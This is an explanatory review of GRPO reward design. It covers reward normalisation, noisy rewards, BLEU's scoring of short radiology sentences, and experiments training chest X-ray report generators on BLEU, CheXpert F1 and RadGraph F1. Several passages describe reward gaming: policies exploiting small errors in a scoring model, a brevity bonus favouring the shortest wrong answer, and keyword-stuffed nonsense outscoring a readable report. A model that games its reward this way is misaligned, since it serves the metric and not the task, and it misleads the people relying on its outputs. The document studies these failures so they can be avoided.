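A study of film recommendations shows how large such noise can be. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to answer Reddit requests that each drew suggestions from an average of 5.3 people. The usual method scores all the model's lists for a request against one person's suggestions. People rarely agree, so which list scores highest depends heavily on whose suggestions the trainer happens to pick. That choice accounted for 85% of the variance in the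 advantages.

Li and colleagues instead credited a title if anyone had suggested it. Their method needed only 25% to 53% as many steps to match the quality that the old method reached after 2,000. The share of comparisons that tied, with every list scoring the same, also fell from 55.0% to 12.4%. The broader credit and the drop in ties probably both contributed to the faster learning. The old method was slow but did not collapse, which fits Gupta and Joshi's conclusion about random errors.

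### When the division magnifies trivial differences

Dense rewards carry the opposite risk, because the division can amplify trivial differences. The four BLEU-4 scores between 0.140 and 0.143 produce advantages as large as those of a group whose scores run from 0 to 1. This helps if the difference of 0.003 reflects a better report, but if it comes from an arbitrary choice of words, training reinforces that choice.

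*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". In image generation, a scoring model often gives similar images nearly identical scores, and the division turns small errors in those scores into large advantages. The policy then learns to exploit the errors. *EFRame* (2025) describes a related case in which the reward combines accuracy with a small bonus, such as one for brevity. When every answer in a group is wrong, only the bonus differs, so with a brevity bonus the shortest wrong answer gets a large positive advantage.

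Li and colleagues had the same problem when they tried a graded reward, the fraction of people who had suggested each title. If one list in a group named a film that one person in 40 had suggested, and no other list scored, that list got the same advantage as if all 40 had suggested the film. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, with its KL divergence from the reference model rising from 0.6 to 47. They treat this as a worst case, because another model trained normally on the same kind of reward once they controlled the length of its lists. Still, they chose the coarser reward, where a title counts as 1 or 0, partly because dividing by the group's spread cannot distort it much. In a group of eight, that spread is always between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the rewards are equal.

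The division can also change what the policy learns. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses policies that predict the probability of an uncertain event, where one random outcome determines the scores of the whole group. If the event happens 70% of the time and the score is 1 minus the squared error, the expected update without the division moves the prediction to 0.7 and stops there. But if the predictions cluster around 0.9, their scores are closer together when the event happens than when it doesn't. The division gives both outcomes equal weight in the update, so the more frequent outcome has the larger total effect and the prediction keeps rising towards 1. Noisy labels could have a similar effect wherever the errors change the spread of the scores as well as their ranking.

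### Signal and noise in the spread

Guo and colleagues' explanation seems to conflict with the vanishing-gradient theorem, under which a small spread stalls learning. The conflict disappears once the spread is split into its sources. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) writes each reward as true quality plus noise. If the two are independent, their variances add:

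variance of rewards = variance of quality + variance of noise

Suppose the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 94% of the variance in reward is signal on a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.2, but only about 4% is signal where that standard deviation is 0.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward on each prompt, which makes the advantages equally large on both. Without this division, the advantages on the second prompt would be just as noisy, but they would do less damage because they would be about a quarter the size of those on the first.

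The theorem shows why learning needs scores that vary with quality, but variation that reflects noise is harmful. The standard deviation of the scores cannot separate the two, but scoring the same outputs against different references can. Li and colleagues found that on their main dataset the reward's standard deviation was 0.175 across the people whose suggestions served as the reference and only 0.022 across the model's lists, so nearly all the spread came from the choice of reference.

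### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed the best-known alternative, Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation or average over each output's length. The paper's objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick calculate the weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The weight is 2 at p = 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, whereas Dr. GRPO weights every question equally.

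In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy at a similar level and made wrong answers much shorter. The shorter answers probably come from the change to length averaging. Dr. GRPO removed length averaging and the division by the spread at the same time, so the test cannot show what the division contributed.

Bay and Yearick isolated the effect of the division in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable success rate. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulated rewards were always correct, though, which is the condition most favourable to the division.

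With noisy rewards, the result was the opposite. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* used a reward model trained on human preferences to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on one benchmark of general instructions from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative writing score on another from 61.1 to 68.1. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, removing it made little difference. The paper's explanation is that a deterministic check has no noise. Such a check has no random noise, but it can still give the same wrong verdict every time. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of four maths-checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

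*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives another reason to drop the division. In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the better output always gets 1 and the other −1. In larger groups with a bonus for varied answers, it shifted the final balance between answers by up to 0.19. A trained nine-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the predicted values.

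Removing the division doesn't correct every bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that another bias arises because only groups with both correct and incorrect outputs produce an update. At a success rate of 5%, a correct output scores 0.95 above the policy's true average. In a group of eight, it scores at most 0.875 above the group's mean, because that mean includes its own score. Dividing by the spread rescales this error but doesn't remove it.

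Dropping the division also changes the scale of the updates. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the advantage of a lone success among eight outputs shrinks by a factor of nearly three. The change can be far greater for a dense metric. If the BLEU scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, their advantages shrink 50-fold while the KL penalty stays the same. The penalty could then prevent almost any change in the policy unless the trainer lowers β.

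Using raw rewards with no comparison within the group is riskier. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's average on five maths benchmarks fell from 32.8 before training to 30.9, while GRPO raised it to 37.3. They removed both the mean subtraction and the division, so the drop may come mainly from losing the subtraction. Without it, rewards between 0 and 1 never give an output a negative training signal.

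A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the updates at a workable size while still giving prompts with trivial differences smaller advantages than prompts with large ones. Li and colleagues compared dividing by the group's and the batch's standard deviation for the 0-or-1 reward based on one person's suggestions. The group's gave better recommendations in six of ten settings and the batch's in four, usually by less than half a point. The choice should matter least for a 0-or-1 reward, because its standard deviation varies little between untied groups.

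## How BLEU gives credit for partial matches

BLEU produces fewer ties than exact match or CheXpert F1 because every phrase that an output shares with the reference can raise its score. It counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the precision for n-grams of length n, meaning the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. BP is the brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r,

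BP = 1 when c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) when c < r

Each part of the formula makes it harder for a bad text to score well. For the reference "there is a small left pleural effusion", which reports a little fluid around the left lung, an output that repeated "effusion" seven times would have a single-word precision of 7/7 if every copy counted. BLEU clips the counts so that an n-gram counts at most as often as it appears in the reference, which lowers the precision to 1/7.

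Matching longer n-grams depends on word order. A copy of the reference with its words reversed would match every individual word but no pair of adjacent words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), from the group that created BLEU, found in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* that single-word matches best predicted human ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning a translation conveys), while matches of longer sequences better predicted ratings of fluency.

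The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, so halving any one of the four precisions lowers the score by the same 16%. In an ordinary average, single-word matches would dominate, because p₁ is usually much larger than p₄. But with a geometric mean, a single precision of zero makes the whole score zero.

Precision doesn't measure what the output leaves out, and the brevity penalty corrects for this only roughly. The phrase "small left pleural effusion" has four perfect precisions and would score 1 without the penalty. With the penalty, it scores e^(1 − 7/4), or 0.47, even though it states the whole finding. Overlong outputs need no separate penalty because the extra words already lower the precisions.

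### Three imperfect sentences

Suppose the policy writes three sentences for this reference:

- A: "there is a small right pleural effusion" (wrong side)
- B: "there is no left pleural effusion" (finding denied)
- C: "there is a left pleural effusion" (correct, but without the size)

Only C has no false statement. The grading rules in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities* (2026) treat a finding on the wrong side as a clinically significant error.

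| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 6/7 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Two-word sequences | 4/6 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Three-word sequences | 2/5 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Four-word sequences | 1/4 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | 0.489 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, one added for n = 2 to 4 | 0.592 | 0.411 | 0.503 |

Every word of C appears in the reference, but because C omits "small", none of its four-word sequences match. It therefore scores 0, the same as the sentence that denies the finding. If these three sentences formed a GRPO group, the wrong-side sentence would get an advantage of 1.41 and the other two would get −0.71 each. BLEU can therefore be as sparse as exact match on single sentences.

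BLEU's inventors didn't face this problem because they added up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, and at least one sentence nearly always had a four-word match. A trainer can't do the same, because GRPO needs a separate score for each output. Filipek (2025) notes in *TensorBLEU* that one score for a whole batch gives only a weak, averaged signal. If all the outputs in a GRPO group shared one score, there would be no signal.

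### Smoothing

The usual remedy is to smooth the counts so that no precision is zero. Lin and Och (2004), in *ORANGE*, add one to both the matches and the total for n = 2 to 4. For C, the precisions 4/5, 2/4 and 0/3 become 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4, and the score is

(1 × 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4)^(1/4) × 0.846 = 0.503

Other methods change only the zeros. Counting C's missing four-word match as 0.1 of a match gives a score of 0.288, and counting it as half a match gives 0.430. Two trainers using BLEU as the reward could therefore score the same sentence quite differently. A stays ahead of C under all three methods.

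Smoothing brings BLEU closer to human judgments of single sentences, but the agreement remains weak. *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU* (Chen and Cherry, 2014) tested seven smoothing methods against human rankings of translated sentences. For translations into English, the rank correlation was 0.165 without smoothing, 0.226 with add-one smoothing and 0.236 with the best method. This means BLEU agreed with people about which of two translations was better roughly 58%, 61% and 62% of the time.

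When Chen and Cherry used the same scores to tune translation systems, the choice of smoothing made little difference. That may be because long news sentences usually share at least one four-word sequence with a reference. The choice of smoothing probably matters more for short outputs, where zero match counts are common.

### Why the wrong side wins

With smoothing, A scores higher than C only because of the brevity penalty. Without the penalty, C would score 0.595 and A 0.592. BLEU doesn't measure how much a word matters, so it treats "left" like "a". Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) point out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that leaving out a content word lowers the score no more than leaving out a grammatical one. They also note that replacing one unmatched word with another doesn't change the score. For example, "There is a small bilateral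 pleural effusion" scores the same as A.

The position of an error can affect the BLEU score more than its seriousness does. "There is a small left pleural thickening" names a different condition, yet it scores 0.837 with smoothing, compared with 0.592 for A. A wrong word at the end breaks only one n-gram of each length, whereas one in the middle can break up to four four-word sequences.

Correct rewording can cost far more. The grading rules cited above accept "trace pleural fluid on the left" as a match for "small left pleural effusion". Against the full reference it shares only two words, "pleural" and "left", and scores 0.194. In a group with A, B and C, the smoothed scores would give these advantages:

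| Sentence | Smoothed BLEU | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A, wrong side | 0.592 | 1.13 |
| C, size left out | 0.503 | 0.53 |
| B, finding denied | 0.411 | −0.10 |
| Correct rewording | 0.194 | −1.56 |

Training would most strongly discourage a correct sentence and encourage a wrong one. This is reward inversion, where the worse of two outputs gets the higher reward.

Tests on radiology reports show the same weakness. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) made controlled changes to reports on spine scans. Paraphrasing lowered BLEU by 14.2%, but reversing negations lowered it by only 6.6% and swapping anatomical locations by only 5.3%. In the 599 comparisons in *RadSEM* (2026), BLEU-4 picked the right report 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, picked it 56.4% of the time. When the reports came in five levels of severity, BLEU-1 scored the worst level above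 the second worst in 65% of cases.

These tests use errors chosen to expose the metrics' weaknesses, and a policy's own outputs may differ from one another in other ways. If most of a policy's bad reports leave out findings, BLEU may rank its outputs more accurately than it does in these tests. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that BLEU was relatively good at detecting omissions, though it also penalised harmless changes of style.

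### One number that changes with small edits

BLEU gives each sentence a single score, so every word of A gets the same advantage of 1.13, including "right". But that score usually changes when the wording changes. Smoothed BLEU gives the four sentences four different scores, whereas exact match would give them all 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Sampled outputs longer than a few words rarely match the reference in exactly the same number of n-grams, so whole groups seldom tie.

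Different outputs can still get the same BLEU score. Callison-Burch and colleagues took an 18-word translation with ten matching word pairs and cut it between neighbouring words that did not form a matching pair. The eight resulting pieces can go in any of 8! = 40,320 orders without losing a match. Most of those orders are nonsense that a trained policy would hardly ever write, so these ties matter less for training than one might expect from their number.

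A more practical problem is that BLEU can give near-identical outputs the same score. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained translation models on smoothed BLEU. They produced ten candidates per sentence with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial translations and therefore tends to return near-copies. The candidates often differed only in words that the reference lacked, so they received the same score. This left fewer useful examples in each batch, and the reward on validation data was less stable than with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings. GRPO samples its outputs at random, which should give more variety, but a policy that puts most of its probability on one wording could have the same problem.

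### Other overlap scores on the same sentences

BLEU is one of several scores that compare an output with a reference text, and they disagree about A and C:

| Score | A: wrong side | B: finding denied | C: size left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4, smoothed | 0.592 | 0.411 | 0.503 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.923 |
| chrF | 0.804 | 0.727 | 0.773 |
| Edit similarity, by character | 0.897 | 0.816 | 0.842 |
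| Edit similarity, by word | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Sequence similarity | 0.909 | 0.873 | 0.914 |

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines its precision and recall into an F1 score. A and C each have six words in the same order as the reference, but C scores higher because it contains no other words.

chrF compares sequences of one to six characters, usually ignoring spaces. It gives partial credit for related word forms, such as "effusion" and "effusions", which BLEU treats as unrelated. Its standard version gives recall more weight than precision, so the missing word "small" hurts C more than the wrong word hurts A.

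Edit similarity is the graded reward from the film-quotation experiment. Turning "right" into "left" takes four character edits, while restoring "small" and its space takes six. The ranking therefore depends on how the words are spelled. If edits are counted in words instead, each sentence is one edit away and they tie.

Python's standard library computes sequence similarity by repeatedly finding the longest block of characters that two texts share, then dividing twice the number of matched characters by the combined length of both texts. Here, the measure gives nearly the same score to the output with the wrong side and the one with the missing size.

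None of these scores accounts for negation. B contradicts the reference but still scores between 0.41 and 0.87, because "no" counts as one more unmatched word. The scores differ more in how they treat word order. Swapping the two halves of a 60-word report would leave BLEU at about 0.97, since only the n-grams across the join would break. ROUGE-L would fall to around 0.5, because the longest common subsequence can include only one of the halves. BLEU's small penalty for reordering is useful here, since radiologists can list findings in any order.

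Embedding scores are designed to handle paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word or sentence, with similar numbers for similar meanings. BERTScore, as *RadEval* (2025) describes it, compares the embeddings of words in context, so "fluid" can earn credit for matching "effusion". *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) embeds whole sentences and uses the distance between the two reports' sets of sentences as a reward. One version matches each sentence to the nearest one in the other report and averages the distances in both directions, so sentence order does not affect the score.

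How an embedding score would rank A and C depends on the embedding model. Words such as "left" and "right" occur in almost the same contexts, which tends to give them similar embeddings, so naming the wrong side may lower the score very little. *ReEvalMed* found this trade-off more generally in a score based on BERT, an older language model. The score changed little under harmless rewording, but it penalised clinically significant errors too lightly.

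### When overlap is a fair guide

Overlap works better on longer outputs, where a single word choice has less influence. In an otherwise perfect 60-word report, one wrong word in the middle leaves BLEU at 0.96. The score is the same if that word is "right" instead of "left", so a long report can contain a serious error and still score highly. An answer of three words or fewer contains no four-word sequence, which makes BLEU-4 a poor fit for it, even apart from the question of meaning.

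Conventional wording also helps, because if writers nearly always describe a finding in the same way, different words are more likely to mean different content. Radiology reports contain many stock phrases, but *RadEval* notes that their wording still varies enough for n-gram metrics to underestimate good reports.

More references can cover that variation. With several references, BLEU counts an n-gram match with any of them and bases the brevity penalty on the one closest in length to the output. If "trace pleural fluid on the left" were a second reference, the correct rewording would score 1 instead of 0.194. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU agreed with human preferences more often when it had more references, and when these came from stronger models. Extra references also let outputs score well by mixing them, as Callison-Burch and colleagues warn. An output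 can combine phrases from different references and make no sense as a whole.

BLEU is more reliable for comparing similar systems than dissimilar ones. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic translation, BLEU explained 87% of the variation in human adequacy scores across six automatic systems. Adding a seventh entry, which people had helped to edit, reduced that to 14%, because its good translations used words that the references lacked. GRPO compares outputs from one policy on one prompt, so BLEU should be more reliable there, but the four sentences about the effusion show that BLEU can still rank such outputs badly.

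Averages are also easier to rank than single texts. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and human ratings across five sets of translations, three by machines and two by people. Chen and Cherry's result of about 61% agreement on individual pairs is closer to what a trainer faces. Averaging over many prompts partly cancels random misrankings, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias toward the reference's exact wording over a correct paraphrase.

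## Chest X-ray reports: two clinical metrics and BLEU tried as rewards

Guo and colleagues tried CheXpert F1, RadGraph F1 and BLEU-4 as rewards for generating chest X-ray reports. BLEU-4 gave the best results on nearly every measure, including CheXpert F1. Hand-made sentences can expose BLEU's weaknesses, but they don't show how well it works as a reward for model-written reports.

### The training set-up

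Guo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters that accepts images and text. Their main dataset was MIMIC-CXR, which holds 377,110 chest X-rays and 227,827 reports from a Boston hospital.

The model was trained in two supervised stages before any rewards were used. The first trained only the module that converts image features into input for the language model. The second trained more of the model and added hints to the prompt. A separate classifier predicted which of the 14 CheXpert labels applied to each X-ray, and the prompt listed them as possible findings. The second stage raised recall from 0.353 to 0.431, and Guo and colleagues credit the gain mainly to the hints.

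The hints stayed in the prompt during reinforcement fine-tuning, so the model didn't have to learn to diagnose from scratch through the reward. Without the second stage, training on BLEU-4 reached a CheXpert F1 of only 0.446, below the 0.474 from the two supervised stages alone. CMMRL, a 2022 system in the same comparison that also used BLEU-4 as its reward, scored 0.292.

One pass over all 271,000 training examples would have taken about five days on their eight processors, so they dropped reports shorter than 30 tokens and sampled about 10,000 of the rest (the data files on Hugging Face contain 9,974). BLEU is least reliable on short texts, so dropping the short reports probably helped it.

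The policy wrote four reports per image, and training made nine passes over the sample in batches of eight images, or about 11,200 steps. Guo and colleagues also changed GRPO in two ways, and they call the result REVA-PO. The first change gives each report its own KL coefficient:

β = 0.10 − 0.05 × h for a report that scored above its group's average

β = 0.10 + 0.02 × h for a report that scored below it

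Here h is the reference model's average uncertainty about the next token, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the group. A good report gets more freedom where the reference model was unsure, and a bad one gets less. The second change is that every three passes, training resets both the policy and the reference model to the checkpoint with the best validation score, which brings the KL penalty back to zero.

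### CheXpert F1: an early collapse

Guo and colleagues report that training with CheXpert F1 as the reward "consistently" collapsed at an early stage. They attribute this to the wide spread of its scores within groups, but GRPO divides by that spread, so the explanation is incomplete. They do not report the number of runs, training curves or settings for these attempts, and their results table has no row for CheXpert F1, so it is unclear whether the metric, the labelling program or the settings caused the failure.

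The CheXpert F1 used as a reward also differs from the CheXpert F1 reported in the results. The reward scores one report at a time, while the published scores are calculated from overall precision and recall. For example, the 0.474 before reinforcement is the harmonic mean of a precision of 0.526 and a recall of 0.431. A single missed finding can lower one report's score from 1 to 0 but barely changes a score calculated over thousands of reports. So even a policy trained on "the task metric" would be optimising a much more variable quantity than the one used to evaluate it.

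### RadGraph F1: a high score for nonsense

RadGraph F1 varied less within groups, and Guo and colleagues report no collapse with it. They object to its reward inversion, which they illustrate with two candidate reports for a normal X-ray. The reference describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. One candidate report gives the same findings in ordinary sentences. The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and continues in the same way about the heart and bones.

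| | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable report | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Repeated keywords | 0.750 | 0.029 |

The readable report loses credit for paraphrasing. It calls the cardiac silhouette unremarkable, while the reference calls the heart size normal, so the extracted entities differ. The nonsense repeats the reference's terms, and the entity extractor finds them despite the missing grammar. BLEU ranks the two correctly because the nonsense shares almost no word sequences with the reference.

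The readable report's BLEU score depends heavily on the implementation. The 0.167 comes from splitting the text only at spaces and keeping capitals, so "No" doesn't match "no", and "pneumonia" doesn't match "pneumonia" with a full stop attached. Separating the punctuation and ignoring capitals would raise the score to 0.300.

Guo and colleagues don't say whether a model wrote the nonsense or they composed it themselves. The difference matters, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. A model that has just had supervised training on real reports would hardly ever write such a string, and the KL penalty discourages drifting towards one. The results suggest that the policy did not learn this trick:

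| Measure | Before reinforcement | RadGraph F1 as reward | BLEU-4 as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.401 | 0.414 | 0.424 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.277 | 0.281 | 0.293 |
| METEOR | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.170 |
| CheXpert precision | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.569 |
| CheXpert recall | 0.431 | 0.440 | 0.455 |
| CheXpert F1 | 0.474 | 0.480 | 0.506 |

METEOR, another overlap score, also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms. If the RadGraph run had produced lists of keywords, its BLEU-4 would have dropped sharply. It rose slightly instead, as did every other measure in the table. The inversion is a real weakness of the metric, but these results don't show that it harmed training.

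RadGraph F1 rose from 0.220 to 0.246 with BLEU-4 as the reward. Guo and colleagues write that using RadGraph as the reward also improved RadGraph F1.

The largest clinical gain from BLEU-4 was in precision, meaning the reports contained fewer findings that were absent from the references. On one test image, the supervised model overstated how enlarged the heart was and invented several findings, such as a twisted aorta. After training on BLEU-4, the model called the heart mildly enlarged, as the radiologist had, and left out the invented findings. A plausible reason is that invented sentences add unmatched words, which lower the BLEU score.

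### Do BLEU and CheXpert F1 prefer the same reports?

To explain why a score for wording should improve diagnosis, Guo and colleagues compared the two metrics on the same reports. They reused the groups of four reports they had sampled to measure the spread of scores, calculated the advantages each metric would give, and counted how often the signs agreed. They also counted how often both metrics scored the same report highest in its group.

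| | Before reinforcement | After training on BLEU-4 | Expected by chance, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign of advantage | 75.6% | 80.5% | about 50% |
| Same best report | 61.9% | 78.2% | 25% |

The chance figures are not from the paper. If two unrelated metrics each placed half of the reports above the group's average, their signs would agree half the time. If each usually placed three of the four reports above the average, the signs would agree 62.5% of the time by chance. Two unrelated metrics would rank the same report best one time in four.

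Ties complicate both tests. BLEU scores rarely tie, but four reports can easily get the same CheXpert F1, which makes all their CheXpert advantages zero. Guo and colleagues' formula doesn't count a zero as matching a positive or negative sign, so these ties lower the agreement. Before training, at most 24.4% of groups can have tied on CheXpert F1 but not on BLEU, because such groups contribute nothing to the 75.6% agreement.

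For the best report, the effect of ties on chance agreement depends on how the program handles them, which Guo and colleagues don't specify. If it takes the first of the tied reports, chance agreement stays at 25%. If it accepts any of them, chance agreement rises to 50% when two reports share the top score and to 100% when all four do.

The agreement between BLEU and CheXpert F1 therefore looks real, though its exact strength is uncertain. It also resolves a doubt left by the tests on deliberately altered reports, in which BLEU often did little better than guessing. The reports sampled from this policy must have differed in ways that BLEU measures better, such as missing or invented findings. But the agreement can't show that BLEU detects a finding reported on the wrong side, because CheXpert F1 doesn't measure the side either.

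Guo and colleagues interpret the rise after training as a sign that good wording and correct diagnosis had become closely linked in the policy's reports. The rise could also come from tied scores. Training usually makes a policy's outputs more alike, and if some groups came to contain four identical reports, each metric would score those reports equally, which would count as agreement. Counting ties before and after training would settle which explanation is right.

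The agreement helps explain why training on BLEU raised CheXpert F1, but it makes the collapse harder to explain. If the two rewards push at least three-quarters of reports in the same direction, training on CheXpert F1 should bring much of the same benefit as training on BLEU. The cause must be in the remaining reports or in something the test can't detect, such as the policy gradually learning to use phrases that the labelling program misreads.

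### BLEU runs collapsed too

BLEU-4 did not make training stable by itself. When Guo and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the average reward fell towards zero early in training. When they kept the penalty but removed the periodic resets, the run improved at first, levelled off and collapsed at about 6,000 steps, just under five passes through the data. The scores for these runs are far too high for a collapsed policy, so they presumably come from checkpoints saved earlier:

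| Training on BLEU-4 | BLEU-4 | CheXpert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 0.118 | 0.474 | 0.220 |
| Full method | 0.143 | 0.506 | 0.246 |
| Same KL coefficient for every report | 0.138 | 0.484 | 0.239 |
| No resets | 0.134 | 0.481 | 0.241 |
| No KL penalty | 0.132 | 0.463 | 0.235 |

Without the KL penalty, BLEU-4 rose from 0.118 to 0.132 while CheXpert F1 fell below its starting value, so even on this task a higher BLEU score didn't guarantee better diagnostic labels.

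Too much KL penalty can also be a problem. Guo and colleagues attribute the late collapse to a penalty that kept growing as the policy moved away from a fixed reference model. Their formula for the penalty on one token shows how it could take over. If ρ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, then

penalty = ρ − ln ρ − 1

pull on the token's log-probability = β × (ρ − 1)

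The penalty is zero when the two models assign a token the same probability. With β = 0.10, a token that is 18 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a pull of 1.7, which equals the largest advantage possible in a group of four. At 100 times less likely, the pull is 9.9, nearly six times that maximum. The policy seldom samples tokens whose probability has fallen this far, but a batch contains 32 whole reports, and a few such tokens could outweigh the rest.

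So the collapse without resets may be due more to the penalty than to the reward. The same could be true of the CheXpert F1 runs, since a penalty that suits one reward may be too weak or too strong for another. Guo and colleagues don't report adjusting the penalty for each reward.

The ablations also make BLEU-4's lead over RadGraph F1 less certain. The run with the RadGraph reward reached a CheXpert F1 of 0.480, almost the same as BLEU-4 without resets (0.481) or with a uniform KL coefficient (0.484). BLEU-4 reached 0.506 with the full method, which uses resets and a non-uniform KL coefficient. Guo and colleagues don't say whether the RadGraph run used both, and the lack of either could account for most of the gap. Even if it used both, the validation score that picks the checkpoint for each reset would have favoured BLEU, because it consists mostly of text-overlap metrics and gives RadGraph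 F1 a tenth of their weight.

The comparison of rewards includes no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of a difference such as 0.026 in CheXpert F1 comes from chance. Repeats would have been feasible, since a full run takes about a day and a half on eight processors at the reported 12 seconds per step.

The evidence also consists entirely of automatic scores. Guo and colleagues thank a radiologist for help with evaluation, but their tables contain no ratings by radiologists. They warn on their data page that performance on these datasets doesn't establish that a model is safe or effective in clinical use.

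### Exact and graded matching on X-ray reports

Gulluk and colleagues compared rewards on more models but asked only whether a reward for matching the reference works better when it is graded. They trained three models with two to four billion parameters, first on reference reports and then with GRPO. Every reward included a point for the correct format, with the detailed findings and the summary in separate marked sections. One version used only this format point, another added a reward for exact matches, and two added graded rewards based on sentence embeddings.

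Both graded rewards start from the distance between two sentences u and v:

d(u, v) = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of their embeddings)

The Chamfer version averages each sentence's distance to its nearest match in the other report, while the Hausdorff version takes the largest of these distances. If three sentences lie 0.05 from their nearest match and a fourth lies 0.45 away, the average is 0.15 and the largest is 0.45. The Hausdorff version therefore penalises an invented or missing finding far more.

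These are the results on MIMIC-CXR, averaged over the three models. CheXbert F1 uses the same 14 labels as CheXpert F1, but a neural network assigns them instead of a set of rules.

| Training | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.316 | 0.202 | 0.495 |
| Format reward | 0.316 | 0.203 | 0.500 |
| Format and exact match | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.473 |
| Format and average distance (Chamfer) | 0.333 | 0.218 | 0.498 |
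| Format and largest distance (Hausdorff) | 0.336 | 0.219 | 0.515 |

Exact match, a sparse reward, made the models worse than supervised training alone. Some outputs must have matched, because otherwise the reward would have added zero to every report's score and the result should look like the row for the format reward. The matches were most likely short summaries with stock wording, in which case training would favour that wording over details specific to the patient.

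The pattern was less consistent on the second dataset, ReXGradient. Exact match raised the average RadGraph F1 from 0.234 to 0.247 but lowered CheXbert F1 for the smallest model from 0.705 to 0.663. The Chamfer reward had the best averages, including a CheXbert F1 of 0.718, but lowered the smallest model's RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224.

Averaged over models, the Hausdorff reward raised both clinical scores on both datasets, although neither score was used in training. This result covers several models, with five random seeds for each score, and fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a graded comparison of texts can improve diagnostic labels. Gulluk and colleagues' experiments suggest that graded matching of text works better than exact matching. But they didn't train on CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 or BLEU, so their experiments don't show whether a text score is a better reward than a clinical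 one.

### Other work that rewards clinical metrics

Several groups have trained on clinical metrics like those that failed for Guo and colleagues. *HiMed-RL*, the framework in *Beyond N-grams* (2025), combines rewards for wording, medical concepts and diagnostic meaning. In its ablation study, each reward also worked on its own. The reinforcement stage followed supervised training, as it did in REVA-PO. The ablation result counts against any general claim that clinical rewards destabilise training, though the concept and meaning scores are not CheXpert F1.

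*EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family on MIMIC-CXR. The reward adds up RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore, a metric that compares medical entities by their embeddings. Reports tie far less often on this sum than on CheXbert F1 alone, because two reports with the same labels will usually differ in their entities. The training also includes edits to the sampled reports, so a group can contain better reports than the policy would have written unaided. When Zhang and colleagues compared rewards, they used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the spread of the group's rewards.

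They also chose the micro-averaged version of CheXbert F1, which pools all 14 labels before calculating a score. The macro-averaged version calculates a score for each label and averages the results. On a single report, most labels are absent from both texts, so their F1 is zero divided by zero. The macro average then depends on an arbitrary rule for scoring those labels.

*Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) keeps BLEU in the reward, which combines text-overlap metrics with a clinical score. The overlap part weights BLEU-4 and METEOR at 5/11 each and ROUGE-L at 1/11. The method samples five reports per image and trains on the full MIMIC-CXR training set of about 271,000 examples.

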